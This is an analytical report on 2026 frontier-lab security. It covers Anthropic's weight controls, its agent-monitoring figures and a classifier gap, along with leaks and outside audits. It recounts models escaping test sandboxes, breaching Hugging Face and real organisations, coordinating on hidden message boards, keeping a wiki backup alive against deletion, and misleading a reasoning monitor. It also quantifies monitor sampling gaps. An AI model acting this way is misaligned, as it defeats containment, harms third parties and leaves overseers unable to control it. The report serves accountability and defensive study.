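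| A second person's approval | Stop one employee or stolen account from reaching the weights alone | Check a sample of requests, including refusals |
| Approved software only | Block malware on employees' devices | Run a harmless unapproved program |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Send staff a simulated phishing message |
| Approved devices only | Keep unknown computers away from the weights | Log in from another laptop with a valid account |
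| Cloud storage restrictions | Keep copies inside the protected area | Try to save dummy weights elsewhere |
| Hourly logins for powerful accounts | Limit how long a stolen session works | Inspect session records |
| Separated networks | Stop an intruder from moving to sensitive systems | Start an attack from an ordinary business system |
| Central monitoring | Spot suspicious patterns | Time the first alert in an unannounced test |
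| Approved network locations only | Make stolen credentials useless elsewhere | Use a test credential from outside |

People who have only the public report can't run any of these tests, and the list leaves out the numbers that would show how strong the controls are. In a hypothetical example, if the weights fill 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 100 megabits a second without setting off an alarm, copying them takes less than two days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about six months. Anthropic says its limits make theft slower and easier to detect, but doesn't publish the limits.

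Readers can check the list against the six types of attack that Anthropic names in the same appendix, which include physical attacks and attacks through suppliers. None of the ten controls deals directly with break-ins at offices, and only a few would help against a compromised supplier. In 2025 Anthropic did describe office security, checks on outside software and more than 100 new controls in total, but the list can't support a claim that it has covered all six types. Cathedral later got into some of Anthropic's business systems through suppliers' software.

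Comparing editions is also useful. In February, Anthropic marked one omission in its list of ten controls, in a footnote to the rule on second-person approval. It also removed an entire neighbouring appendix, including the title, for public safety. By August, six of the same ten controls had hidden caveats. Readers can't tell whether the controls had become weaker or Anthropic had examined them more carefully and found more to admit.

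### How to read the monitoring figures

Anthropic publishes much more about how it monitors its own AI agents. In February, one of its models was checking at least 10% of the code changes and commands that its coding agent produced for more than 90% of employees. It raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

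In early tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks and all five attacks that staff had edited into real transcripts. Five is a small sample. A monitor that catches only 55% of such attacks would catch all five about one time in 20. Anthropic also tested the monitor without the filter, which could have discarded some correct alerts. Staff didn't refine the five edited attacks against the monitor, as a determined attacker might.

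The August figures include the share of traffic that the monitors sample, which was 0.2% for one category of internal traffic. A single harmful action in that category therefore had a one in 500 chance of being checked. There would have to be about 350 such actions for an even chance that the monitors checked at least one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the cybersecurity incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all happened in this category. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such unflattering figures, especially since readers can use them to work out how much the monitoring could miss.

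### Eleven months without biological filters

The most serious failure in the August report was the gap described earlier, which left about 133 million contractor exchanges without biological classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap accidentally gave contractors an exemption that customers could get only by showing that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules.

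Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic later admitted that many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even the less skilled attackers it worries about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, especially in red-teaming.

Because the faulty setting had also disabled logging, Anthropic had to go back to the original conversations and have a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Planned red-teaming accounted for 378 of the other 440, leaving 62 that came from neither.

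Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon would take sustained help.

That conclusion is plausible, but an attacker hired as a red-teamer would probably have been among the 378, and staff read only 30 of those. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with checking 133 million exchanges.

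Anthropic disclosed all this on August 14, about four months after the classifiers came back on. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. That conclusion is sensible because the failure had disabled the records that should have revealed it.

### What could have revealed the gap sooner

Most of the evidence discussed so far would not have revealed the gap. A scan of Anthropic's internet-facing systems can't show whether a classifier is running. Penetration testers look for ways to break in, but the contractors already had permission to use the models. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty tested the public version of Claude, where the classifiers were on. A SOC 2 auditor might have found it, but only if Anthropic had included both the contractor platforms and the classifiers in the examination.

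The contractors were in a better position to notice the classifier gap, since any of them who asked a question that the public model would have blocked could have seen their version answer it. But a red-teamer might reasonably have assumed that the filters were off on purpose. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate problem, a few contractors' use of a stolen API key. Anthropic fixed the classifier gap the same month, so its investigation of the tip may have uncovered the gap, but the timing alone doesn't show this.

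The model inventory in Anthropic's February risk report lists where people could use each model, including three commercial cloud platforms, Anthropic's own service and internal systems, but it doesn't mention the contractor platforms. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic wrote that its automatic screening for uses such as bioweapons development ran "heavily but not universally on internal traffic". These details could have led a careful reader to ask which traffic was exempt and how contractors reached the models, but nobody could have worked out the answers from the report.

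A simple table counting classifier alerts for each way of reaching the models would have been a much better signal. Sonnet 5 later flagged about nine conversations per million exchanges on the contractor platforms. The original classifiers would have produced a different number, but a total of zero after tens of millions of exchanges should have prompted questions.

Anthropic could also have sent a standard test question through every access route each day and checked that the classifiers blocked it. The test would have had to check the model's answer, because the faulty setting had also turned off the logs. A trusted outsider could run this test without seeing the weights or any customer's data, and the lab could publish the pass rate.

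### What METR's reviews found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has seen confidential versions of several Anthropic reports. One of them, from February 2026, assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR received an unredacted copy and then reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent in March. METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

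METR was more critical of the section on automated research in the February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the limited range of answers and how the questions were framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

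After learning what Anthropic planned to change, METR (2026) had no remaining complaints about how the company presented the available evidence. It still thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review led to the correction of an error and made this disagreement public, even though METR and Anthropic rated the risk the same.

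METR's access to Anthropic's August report varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

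The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

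Because METR had seen the private report, it could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of the August report described AI's boost to Anthropic's research as large but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its best estimate was just below a factor of two and more likely too high than too low, but it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

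The difference matters because one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't the same thing, but a reader would still want to know that the estimate was close to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

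### Whether a security expert has reviewed the security sections

METR's reviews of these reports focus on sabotage, misalignment and automated research, not the appendix on weight security. Its wider work covers some security questions. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR staff embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have also found weaknesses in the companies' internal systems for monitoring AI agents, which are different from the defences that protect the weights from theft.

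Anthropic's rules don't require a security specialist to review a risk report. Reviewers must have experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, no financial interest in the company, and good reasons to be candid. Anthropic can give different sections to different experts, so it could choose a security firm for the weight-security appendix. It must arrange a full outside review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions prevent readers from properly judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require an outside review of all or part of any risk report.

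When Anthropic published the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the trust had not requested a review of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi recommends that the trust at least request one next time. The report's section on misalignment includes a review by Mythos 5, which took the model 24 minutes. This is no substitute for a review requested by the trust, because a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

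The penetration testers and auditors Anthropic hires have presumably examined some of the ten controls, but their findings are private. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's post, was based on only the public version. No security specialist appears to have published a review of the full appendix.

Such a review could be useful without revealing secrets. Anthropic's policy already calls for outside reviewers to judge whether its redactions are reasonable and whether the hidden material affects their disagreements with the company. A security specialist could read the six hidden caveats and tell the public whether any undermines the claim that Anthropic can stop most attackers from stealing its weights.

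## What security incidents reveal

Suppose two labs each suffer ten intrusions in a year. The first detects eight and discloses all eight, while the second detects two and discloses one. Ranking the labs by disclosed incidents would make the first look eight times worse, even though both had the same number of intrusions and the second failed to detect eight of its ten.

The number of incidents a lab makes public is the number of intrusions multiplied by the share it detects and the share of those it discloses. For the second lab, that is 10 × 20% × 50%, or one. If its monitoring were as good as the first lab's and it still disclosed half of what it found, its public total would rise to four, even though the number of intrusions stayed at 10.

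Incident totals also depend on how hard a lab looks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. By September it was reporting a fourth, which predated the other three. Totals also depend on what counts as an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counted 19 attempts by two models to compromise real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers tied all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, a figure that presumably covers much more than successful break-ins.

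A lab with no known incidents may have had some and not disclosed them. After OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked another company, an expert told Scientific American that some companies may not have been as forthcoming. If customers and journalists punish the lab that reports the most incidents, every lab has a reason to look less hard for them and publish less.

### Five questions about an incident

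The details of one incident are usually more informative than the total number of incidents. Outsiders should first ask who discovered the incident. If the lab's own monitoring caught it, at least some of that monitoring works, but if the lab first heard about a leak from a reporter, its monitoring missed it. Outsiders should also ask how long the incident lasted, because every check during that time failed to catch it.

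A security incident is evidence about the lab's claims for the control that failed. A leaked document, for example, bears on claims about document storage, and an escape from a test bears on claims about containment. Outsiders can also compare the lab's first account with what emerged later. First accounts are nearly always incomplete, but if every correction makes the lab look worse, outsiders have reason to be more skeptical of its first account of the next incident.

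Finally, outsiders can check whether the same failure happened again. Every large organisation makes mistakes, but a lab that repeats one had a warning and a chance to fix the cause, so a repeated failure is stronger evidence of poor security than a single one.

### Anthropic's leaks in spring 2026

In March 2026, Fortune found that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files where anyone could open them, including a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model. A few days later, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this leak exposed about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

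The code got out through a routine update. Someone had left an internal debugging file in the package, and the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. An outsider, Chaofan Shou, quickly noticed the leak, and developers copied the code across GitHub within hours (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*). Outsiders found both leaks, and even a fast response could not have recovered the code.

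Anthropic called the second leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Fortune that large companies usually have several checks before code is released and that Anthropic seemed to lack them. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If so, those safeguards did not stop a package that exposed the company's source code.

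An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic removed the software and took the code down. Judged by recurrence, the later exposure is the worst of Anthropic's spring incidents, even though the code itself was not especially dangerous.

In April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Anthropic's Mythos model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that came from the breach at Mercor, the training-data company hit through LiteLLM. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

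This appears to be the same episode as the contractors' two weeks of access to Mythos described at the start. Anthropic's first statement was accurate but gave very little detail. The public didn't learn until August that the model had been running without its biological classifiers.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. He also concluded that China must have already gained access, but that is a guess. The Discord group had a contractor's help, and it used the model through Anthropic's servers without obtaining a copy of the weights.

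### Leaks at other labs

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual. The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times in July 2024, so for more than a year an outsider counting incidents would have missed it.

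TechSpot reported in October 2026 on the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A microphone would be more useful for collecting research know-how than for stealing weights. If the accusation is true, outsiders would learn the most about OpenAI's security from how the company found the device and how long it had been there.

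In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google has one of the largest security teams in the industry, so its failure to stop Ding is a reason to doubt any lab that sounds confident it can stop its own employees from stealing files.

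An xAI employee published a key to the company's private models on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2025 that GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked secrets, had warned the employee on March 2 and found the key still working on April 30. The delay in disabling the key suggests that the warning never reached anyone responsible for security.

Meta's LLaMA is a rare public example of a weight leak. In 2023 Meta shared the model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta had given copies to many people it could not supervise, so the leak didn't require a break-in. The open DeepSeek database described earlier was a more basic failure, since it had no password. But DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so it needed to protect users' conversations and its secret keys there.

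Anthropic's mistakes that spring look less unusual compared with these cases. The public knows more about Anthropic's mistakes partly because reporters watch the company closely, and partly because it later published details that nobody could have forced it to disclose.

### What a packaging mistake says about the weights

Anthropic's main defence is that its source-code leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leak also exposed no model weights. Critics reply that a company that has twice published its own source code by mistake may be equally careless with its weights. Axios wrote that the leak "deepens questions about operational security" at a lab that markets itself as putting safety first.

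The defence is partly convincing. A release system exists to send files to the public, so it automatically publishes any wrong file in a package, while the systems that hold the weights are supposed to keep them from getting out. Weights are also too large to go out in a software update unnoticed. Half a million lines of code take up perhaps 20 megabytes, so if a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, they are about 100,000 times larger.

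But weights could also leak simply because someone forgot a copy on a poorly guarded server, as RAND warned. Anthropic's two March leaks were similar, since the 3,000 files and the source archive were in storage that the public could reach. The same mistake could expose weights unless Anthropic's storage restrictions cover every copy, which outsiders can't check.

Small leaks can also help attackers cause larger ones. Paz was less worried about direct access to Anthropic's models than about what the code revealed of the company's internal systems. The Discord group had already used leaked information about Anthropic's practices to find Mythos.

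A single packaging mistake is weak evidence about how well a lab protects its model weights, because well-run software companies make such mistakes too. The repetition is stronger evidence, since a lab that is slow to add an automatic check after one mistake may be slow elsewhere. Anthropic could answer the critics by publishing how often its searches have found weights outside approved storage. Even a small number above zero would be more persuasive than another statement that this leak contained no weights.

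Labs often say they found "no evidence" of harm, but that finding is only as reliable as the records they searched. In April 2026 OpenAI reported a security issue involving a developer tool called Axios. *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or altered its software. To judge that finding, readers would need to know which logs OpenAI checked and how far back they went, because logs can be incomplete. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, the logs that should have recorded suspicious exchanges were switched off.

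### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, the labs' own models carried out the intrusions. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym in sandboxes (isolated computer environments), with the models' usual cyber safeguards turned off. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a service on OpenAI's own network.

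The models found previously unknown flaws in that service, used it to reach the internet and searched for the answers. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the models' behaviour. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

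Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* says lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, and the company connected the two events on July 20. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

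The longer timeline is more damaging to OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unintended internet access to May 26.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
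| July 5 | Security staff opened an incident after the package service failed |
| July 8 | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and agents regained internet access |
| July 19 | A new alert led staff to start shutting down the tests |

The escape is only moderate evidence of carelessness, because an unknown flaw can defeat even a careful lab's security. The missed warnings are stronger evidence. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, so the tests started again. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

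OpenAI's first account, published on July 21, was right about the main facts. OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible, had exploited an unknown flaw and had been trying to cheat on a test. It also called the test environment "highly isolated" and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, without mentioning the warnings in May and June. A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on other services, and the August report supplied the remaining details. OpenAI had labelled the first account preliminary, and it was more incomplete than false, but someone who read only that version would have thought the company's detection worked much better than it did.

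### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The company began the review on July 23, stopped all cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by July 24.

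In each incident, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment, built by the testing firm Irregular, was connected to the internet. One model attacked a real organisation whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

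Anthropic's models therefore didn't need to get past any barrier. A check before the tests began could have found the open connection, so this was a simpler operational failure than OpenAI's. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI's incident did more damage and came after clearer warnings.

Nobody noticed Anthropic's three incidents, the earliest from April, while they were happening. The two victims Anthropic could reach at first had not detected them either. Anthropic deserves credit for looking for incidents and publishing what it found, since those victims might otherwise never have known.

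The first account was incomplete. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. One of its models reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that the newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. When researchers reran the newest model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance. They also concluded that the models had tended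 to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

The September account is more credible than the July one because Anthropic itself published corrections that made the company look worse. Anthropic has also given METR broad access to transcripts and permission to question employees, initially for eight weeks.

### Irregular's role

Irregular builds test environments for several AI companies, and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in them. On August 4, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had found a very similar case, in which OpenAI's models were mistakenly connected to the internet and broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that an incident at Meta also involved Irregular.

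If one supplier's mistake caused failures at three labs, an outsider shouldn't count them as three independent signs that the industry is careless. But each lab still failed to check the supplier's work, and a lab has a strong reason to check when it gives a contractor an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

The accounts of what went wrong differ slightly. Anthropic describes a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's staff knew that some environments were online and Anthropic's staff assumed theirs were not. A dated copy of the agreed test specification would resolve much of the discrepancy. Irregular's public comments at the time were more general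 and called for closer cooperation across the industry.

The UK institute's 19 attempts had another cause. Its researchers had deliberately given the models internet access without telling them to avoid using it. The models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails, among other things. The sandbox worked as designed, but nothing stopped the models from misusing the access they had.

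| Tests | How the models got online | What was missing | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Through unknown flaws in an internal service | Stronger isolation, monitoring, a response to early warnings | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Through a connection left open by mistake | A check before each test, live monitoring | Anthropic, months later |
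| OpenAI's test at Irregular | Through access given by mistake | An agreed procedure | Irregular |
| UK AI Security Institute | Through access given on purpose | Limits on use, live monitoring | The institute |

In *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026), Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said he was surprised that labs "taking safety this seriously" still had no "Fort Knox" sandbox, but not that such capable models had broken into real systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. That was fair in July, but the evidence for a pattern grew much stronger over the next two months.

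Both labs point out that the models in these tests lacked the safeguards on their public products. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a version of ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is a good reason not to infer that a customer's chatbot will attack someone. But the missing safeguards don't excuse a failure of containment, because labs justify removing them by promising that the sandbox will hold.

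### Disclosures that came late

More cases emerged in August and September, some of them older than the Hugging Face attack. In June, agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and one made a backup page that would outlast the administrator's deletions, which went in alphabetical order. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that outside researchers traced the activity to OpenAI, which acknowledged it. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about it while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, and is now working on a framework for disclosing such incidents.

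Also in June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. On September 25 the company disclosed that agents searching American government websites had gone beyond their instructions, for instance by reposting public information from the financial regulator elsewhere online. Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI has not confirmed this.

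None of these incidents was as serious as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote in late July that it had found no other activity of that severity or scale, and the statement still seems to be true. But for weeks it left readers unaware of smaller incidents that showed the same behaviour. If a lab published a running list of incidents, with the date it discovered each one and the date it told those affected, outsiders could measure the delay.

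### The fixes and an early test of them

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and kept its largest planned run on hold. It began building stronger sandboxes and separating risky work from the internet, so that compromising one service would not be enough to escape. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

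Anthropic paused some tests and higher-risk training. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts by a model, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who receive unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. Their test environments have no internet access by default, and the testers should verify this before every test. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because models faced with an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere. Anthropic had moved staff to security in the spring, but it concedes that this work did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

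Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious software package because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor. Anthropic is trying to fix this, but the result shows that a lab could truthfully report that it monitors every test and still miss its worst incident.

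On September 20, soon after OpenAI introduced new defences, a research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

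Detection time had fallen from weeks in the summer to minutes, but the response had not improved as much. If the alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule, staff let the run continue for about five times as long as the rule allows. The basic failure was also the same as in the summer, because a model that OpenAI meant to keep offline had again escaped, though through a different gap.

Five days later, OpenAI announced its second pause in three months, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. It suspended training, tests and the use of tools by its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and attacked its defences again. It will not resume training the model that escaped and plans to start a new run instead.

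## Audits with access to a lab's internal systems

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from records that the labs searched themselves. An auditor working inside OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message board from the team that saw it, and asked why the tests were still running. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers, who usually test a finished model shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face attack that way because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hopes to do this kind of work inside labs itself, but it is right about the timing.

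The most detailed plan for these audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). They want independent experts with access to a lab's confidential information to verify its safety and security claims and judge its practices against recognised standards. The audits would cover information security, including theft of model weights, as well as misuse, unintended model behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Several of the authors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have a stake in the plan's adoption.

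### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An audit can be accurate about the system it examined and still mislead readers about the company as a whole. For example, an audit of the public version of Claude in early 2026 would have found that the biological classifiers worked, even though contractors were using models without them. A lab may also protect its customer product well but neglect the machines that store the weights, or change a setting the day after the auditor leaves.

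Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study a lab's models and software, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because a lab that can't account for its chips may be training or running models the auditor doesn't know about. Knowing who makes each decision, and whether staff tend to cut corners, helps an auditor judge how far to trust the lab's documents.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

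The plan grades audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by how much confidence their conclusions warrant. The level doesn't measure the lab's security, so auditors could conclude with high confidence from an AAL-3 audit that a lab's defences are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
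| AAL-2 | Samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Every model, system and relevant decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
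| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 can reveal obvious gaps, and AAL-2 can reveal negligence or a lab's habit of reporting only its best results. An auditor needs AAL-3 to detect most deliberate concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the lab tries hard to cheat, as a government might under an arms control treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

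The forecast for AAL-2 was partly right. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, which is at least as deep as AAL-2 requires. But AAL-2 also depends on standard methods. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what inside evaluators should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed heavy investment from early 2026, and much of the technology for AAL-4 is still experimental.

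Stating the level should help with a problem familiar to financial auditors. The public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Labs may also fix problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for security, but it means the final report describes better security than the auditor first found, so the report should list the repairs.

### One claim at each level

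Suppose a lab claims that no single employee can copy its model weights. This is true only if the lab knows where every copy is, every way to access a copy requires a second person, and nobody can remove that requirement alone. For instance, an administrator who can edit the approval system might be able to approve a request in a colleague's name. The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* suggest what an auditor would do, though the paper doesn't work through this example.

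An AAL-1 auditor would read the access policy, get a signed statement that it is in force and interview the head of security. If the answers were consistent, the auditor could conclude that the lab has a sensible rule and that senior staff understand it. The auditor would have to trust that software enforces the rule and that the lab's list of copies of the model's weights is complete. Most of the work at this level is testing the model's behaviour, which doesn't show who can copy the weights.

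At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the storage system's log of each time someone opens a file of weights with the approval system's log of each permission. Every opening should match a permission granted by a different person, and any opening without one shows that there is a way around the approval rule. The auditor would also interview engineers separately about what they do when a server fails at night and the approver is unavailable, because emergency accounts are a likely exception to the rule. These checks would give good evidence about the systems that produced the logs, but they could miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a server that keeps no logs.

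An AAL-3 auditor could search for copies of the weights without relying on the lab's list, such as by scanning all its storage for files of the right size. The auditor could also arrange for an engineer with ordinary access to try, alone and unannounced, to copy a dummy file that the lab's systems treat as real weights. Only the auditor and one executive would know about the attempt beforehand. The auditor would record how far the engineer got and when the security team noticed. One success would refute the claim, and several failures by different routes would support it for those routes only.

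At AAL-4 the auditor would assume that the lab might have staged all of this. Several teams that share no tools would repeat the work using logs the lab can't alter without being noticed, and inspectors would visit data centres at short notice. Other testers would attack the verification tools, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft. Even if the lab passed every check, the audit wouldn't show that it could stop two employees working together from copying the weights, because the lab never claimed it could.

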